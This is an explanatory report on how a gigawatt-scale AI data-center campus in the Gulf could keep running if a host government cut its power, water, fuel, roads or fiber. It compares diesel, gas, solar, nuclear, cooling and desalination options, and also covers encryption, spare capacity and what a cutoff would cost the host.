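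One day would take 167 billion Btu, or about 4.6 million cubic meters of gas at 1,037 Btu per cubic foot, a typical value for American pipeline gas. Simple-cycle turbines, which have no steam stage, typically need more than 10,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, according to the EIA, so they would use about 6.6 million cubic meters or more a day.

A data center cannot store a month's supply of gas on site at ordinary pressure. Liquefying the gas reduces it to about 1/600 of its volume, or about 7,700 cubic meters for each day of supply, but requires a terminal and special tanks. A cheaper fallback is a turbine that can also burn diesel. In a combined-cycle plant, it would need about 5 million liters a day, slightly less than the generators would.

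A plant of this size would probably cost $2 billion or more and give an attacker another target. Brookings notes that disabling cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline, and that hardening is costly and may not withstand sustained swarms of cheap drones.

Solar power with batteries needs no daily fuel deliveries, and Abu Dhabi is building a plant of almost exactly the right size. Masdar (2026), the state-owned developer, expects 5.2 gigawatts of panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to deliver one gigawatt around the clock from 2027, for $6.1 billion. To supply 24 gigawatt-hours a day, the panels must produce the equivalent of 4.6 hours at full output, plus somewhat more to cover battery losses. Full batteries would last 19 hours at one gigawatt, which is enough for any night but not for a two-day dust storm.

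Power supply could also fall short in winter. MEED Projects' *EWEC/Masdar* (2025) gave April to October as the period of round-the-clock supply, a limit that Masdar's announcement does not mention. If that limit still applies, a campus with such a plant would need another source of power from November to March.

The plant also covers 90 square kilometers, according to pv magazine (2025), about three and a half times the 26 square kilometers originally planned for the entire Abu Dhabi campus. Five such plants, enough for all five gigawatts, would cover 450 square kilometers and cost about $30 billion. They would help against a hostile host only if the panels, batteries and connecting lines were part of the protected site. If the host's utility owned the plant and the line, it could cut off the campus's power as easily as it could cut off power from any other station.

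A reactor would nearly eliminate fuel deliveries. A 1,000-megawatt reactor discharges about 20 metric tons of spent fuel a year, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, and needs a similar amount of fresh fuel. The diesel generators would burn about 1.8 million tons a year. The UAE's Barakah nuclear plant refuels its reactors every 18 months, according to ENEC, the Emirati nuclear company. The campus would need other power during each refueling unless it had a second reactor.

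But Barakah also shows that a reactor can take so long to build that an AI company could wear out two generations of chips in the meantime. The UAE announced the $20 billion deal for its four reactors in December 2009, and the first entered commercial operation in April 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Framatome to supply nuclear fuel to UAE's Barakah plant*.

A site with its own reactor still depends partly on the grid, because the reactor's safety systems normally draw on outside power. In May 2026, a drone strike set fire to a generator outside the Barakah nuclear plant's inner perimeter, and unit 3 lost its outside supply. Inspectors later judged the response effective, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026). A host could also stop a guest's reactor by having its nuclear regulator suspend the license.

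### Cooling in a hot climate

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, and the cooling method determines whether the site also depends on water. Evaporative cooling removes about 2.4 million joules of heat for each liter of water that evaporates. A one-gigawatt campus gives off 86.4 trillion joules a day, so cooling it this way would evaporate about 36 million liters daily. The cooling towers would need more water to flush out the salt that builds up in them.

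That figure, 36 million liters a day, is nearly double the 19 million that the World Economic Forum gives for the largest AI sites. Both figures can be right if a site evaporates water only in the hottest hours or uses less than a gigawatt. Either amount is far too much to bring by road, since the larger would fill 1,200 tankers a day. A week's reserve at that rate would fill a reservoir five meters deep covering five hectares. The Forum suggests using recycled or non-potable water, which would spare the drinking supply but would usually still arrive through the host's pipes.

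Closed-loop cooling circulates the same water through sealed pipes and releases the heat to the air through large radiators, so it needs hardly any refilling. It works less well in hot weather, because a radiator can't cool water below the temperature of the air around it. If the air is at 45 °C and the servers need cooler water, the operator has to run chillers, which work like giant refrigerators.

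If a chiller moves four units of heat for each unit of electricity, the campus would spend up to 200 of its 1,000 megawatts on chilling, leaving 800 for computing. On diesel, the chillers would account for 40 of the 200 daily tankers. Chilling takes a lot of power, but 40 tankers of fuel are much easier to arrange than 1,200 of water, so closed-loop cooling is the better choice where a cut-off is a concern. Chips that tolerate warmer water reduce the electricity needed for chilling. Either system needs backup power for its pumps, because densely packed servers overheat within minutes when the water stops moving.

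The planners in Abu Dhabi seem to have reached a similar view. A source told Reuters that the redesign would probably add backup power and cooling systems, along with blast-resistant concrete, The Straits Times reported.

### A site on the coast

A coastal campus could desalinate its own water with a small share of its power. Modern desalination plants use roughly 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours per cubic meter, so producing 36 million liters a day would take about five megawatts, or half a percent of the campus's power. The plant would need to be about four times the size of the one at Guantánamo. Marks, in *The Landlord Question*, expects gigawatt-scale AI projects in Saudi Arabia to require new desalination capacity for cooling. If that capacity were inside the campus fence, the host could not divert the water to a city during a shortage.

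Ships also carry fuel in far larger loads than trucks. A medium-sized tanker with 50 million liters of diesel would supply the campus for eight days, and a typical liquefied gas carrier could supply a combined-cycle plant for about three weeks. The jetty, pipes and gas terminal would probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The limit is legal as well as military. A ship would have to enter the host's waters to reach the campus's jetty, and the host's coast guard could turn it back. A private operator would need a right of access by sea as clear as the one in the Guantánamo lease, and a government willing to defend that right.

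Geography further narrows the choice of sites in the UAE. Abu Dhabi's coast lies inside the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran effectively closed in 2026. The emirate of Fujairah faces the open sea outside the strait and has some of the mountains that would suit the underground sites Emirati planners are considering. A campus there would still be within range of Iran's missiles, but its fuel ships would not have to pass through the strait.

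### Roads, airspace and evacuation

Fuel would make up nearly all the weight of the supplies a blockaded campus needed. A crew of 300 would need about a ton of food and a few thousand liters of drinking water a day, which fits in one truck. The operator could cheaply store several months of food and water and keep beds on site, so the crew could keep working for a time if the host closed the gate. Replacing the crew would be harder, because people would want to go home after several weeks and their replacements would need visas as well as an open road.

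A shortage of spare parts would affect the campus more slowly. If 5% of the servers failed each year and no replacements arrived, the campus would lose about 0.1% of its computing capacity a week. But a failed transformer could disable a whole hall at once. Large transformers can weigh over 100 tons, often take more than a year to replace and usually travel by ship and heavy truck. An operator that fears a long dispute should keep spare transformers and pumps on site before it stockpiles chips.

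Closed airspace would delay specialists and urgent parts, but aircraft could not replace the fuel trucks even if the airspace were open. The campus would need six million liters of diesel a day, weighing about 5,000 metric tons. Delivering that would take about 65 full loads a day by C-17, a large US military transport plane that can carry about 77 tons. Even Guantánamo's water tanker *Tallulah*, filled with diesel, would have supplied the campus for less than three days.

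Evacuating the machines would take fewer truckloads than fueling them for a week. A rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips weighs roughly 1.5 tons and draws about 140 kilowatts, so 800 megawatts of computing would fill about 5,700 racks. At six racks to a truck, moving them would take about 950 truckloads, as many as five days of fuel deliveries. Disconnecting and packing the racks would take much longer. A host that had closed the road to fuel tankers would be unlikely to let trucks full of chips through, so the operator would have to start moving them before relations broke down.

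The campus needs a procedure that lets the last crew lock the equipment, shut it down safely and drive out within about an hour, because an attacker may give little warning. The land routes out of the UAE lead to Oman and Saudi Arabia. Staff might need permission to enter either country, and their employer could arrange this in advance.

### Fiber and satellite links

Even a campus with its own power is of little use if customers can't connect to it. The World Economic Forum treats fiber networks as fairly resilient because traffic can take another route around a break. Rerouting works well when a ship's anchor or a digging crew cuts a cable, but it is little help if the host government wants the campus offline. Every cable from the campus starts on the host's land, and the government can order all the operators to disconnect it. Routes through two neighboring countries would protect the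 site against an attack on the undersea cables, but not against such an order.

A satellite dish would bypass the host's cables, though it would normally need the host's radio license, much as an embassy needs consent for its transmitter. It could transmit enough data to rescue the most valuable files. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which a link of one gigabit per second could send in about four and a half hours. The same link could not carry the normal traffic of a gigawatt campus, especially images and video. Training needs much less outside communication and could continue for a while with no link at all if the data and software were already on site.

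### Encryption and spare capacity

Encrypting stored files is fairly easy, but protecting a model while it runs is harder because the chips have to work on unencrypted numbers. The Forum recommends confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data encrypted outside a protected area and proves to a remote key holder that it is running approved software. The operator could hold the keys in another country and release them only to machines that pass this check. If the host cut the power before seizing the servers, the unencrypted copies in working memory would be lost.

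Confidential computing slows the machines somewhat and takes considerable engineering, but it costs much less than a power plant. If the keys are kept off site and the host cuts the fiber, the machines can't fetch them, so a campus that shuts down may be unable to restart even with full fuel tanks. Keeping the keys on site would solve that but make a seizure more dangerous. An operator with model weights worth billions of dollars should probably keep them off site and accept the risk of a longer outage, while a government's emergency services might reasonably keep them on site.

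Encryption can't stop anyone from taking the chips. Brookings notes that some, such as Nvidia's H100, are portable enough to smuggle, while the much larger Cerebras WSE-3 is far harder to steal. This difference matters if the thief is a dishonest employee, but not if a government has trucks and several days to remove the chips.

Storing copies elsewhere is the best protection for data and costs little, but spare computing capacity is expensive. A second one-gigawatt campus could cost another $30 billion, the price of Stargate UAE. An operator could spend less by dividing the work among five sites of 250 megawatts each, so that losing one would still leave a gigawatt. The extra 250 megawatts would cost about $7.5 billion at the same price per gigawatt, ignoring the savings from building a single large site.

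The five sites would have to be in different countries to protect against interference by a host government. The UAE's reported plan to spread its campus around the country makes sense as a defense against Iranian missiles, but one government would still control the power, roads and fiber at every site.

According to Brookings, training depends much less on location than answering users' queries does, so a company could resume training on another continent without its customers noticing, provided it had free machines there. Marks reports that American frontier labs have locked in most of their training capacity through 2027 under long-term deals with companies such as Microsoft and Google. Those labs would therefore lose only part of their training capacity if a Gulf site closed, but they might struggle to replace it.

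### What a cut would cost the host

Defenders of Gulf campuses argue that a host would hurt itself by cutting one off. The argument is a serious one in Abu Dhabi, where an Emirati company is paying for the buildings. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, is also quoted in The Straits Times as saying that the first gigawatt should let every UAE government agency and commercial institution connect to the most advanced AI models. If so, a power cut would stop services that Emirati officials and banks use.

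Marks compares a Gulf host to a landlord that owns the building, provides the power and collects the rent. The Saudi state has also invested in data centers, which would earn nothing while they stood empty. But in his account a tenant is even less free to leave than an oil customer, because its data, model weights and customer relationships are on the host's property. The host can therefore expect many tenants to stay after a short interruption.

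A power cutoff would also cost the operator more than the utility. Marks cites a Saudi electricity tariff for cloud computing of 4.8 US cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, a utility that cut off one gigawatt would lose about $1.15 million a day in sales but save the fuel. The operator would lose $5.5 million a day for every $10 billion of idle chips, before counting lost customers. In a heat wave, the host might even benefit, since it could send the electricity to people's air conditioners.

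The host might become less accommodating as the industry grows. Marks reports a projection that AI data centers could use up to 11.6% of Saudi Arabia's electricity by 2030 if growth is high. He argues that the state can absorb the cost of cheap power while data centers use 1% of the country's electricity, but that at 11% it may have to shift the burden to utilities, industry or households. That would give the government a domestic reason to raise the operators' prices or limit their supply, regardless of its relations with their home country.

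A power cut would hurt the host more the longer it lasted. A two-day interruption would cost the utility only about $2.3 million in sales. After a month, the host's own agencies would have gone without the service, the buildings would have earned no rent, and other foreign customers would have had time to reconsider their plans. An operator with fuel for only two days might have to give in before the host lost much. With a 30-day reserve, it could keep working while the host's losses grew.
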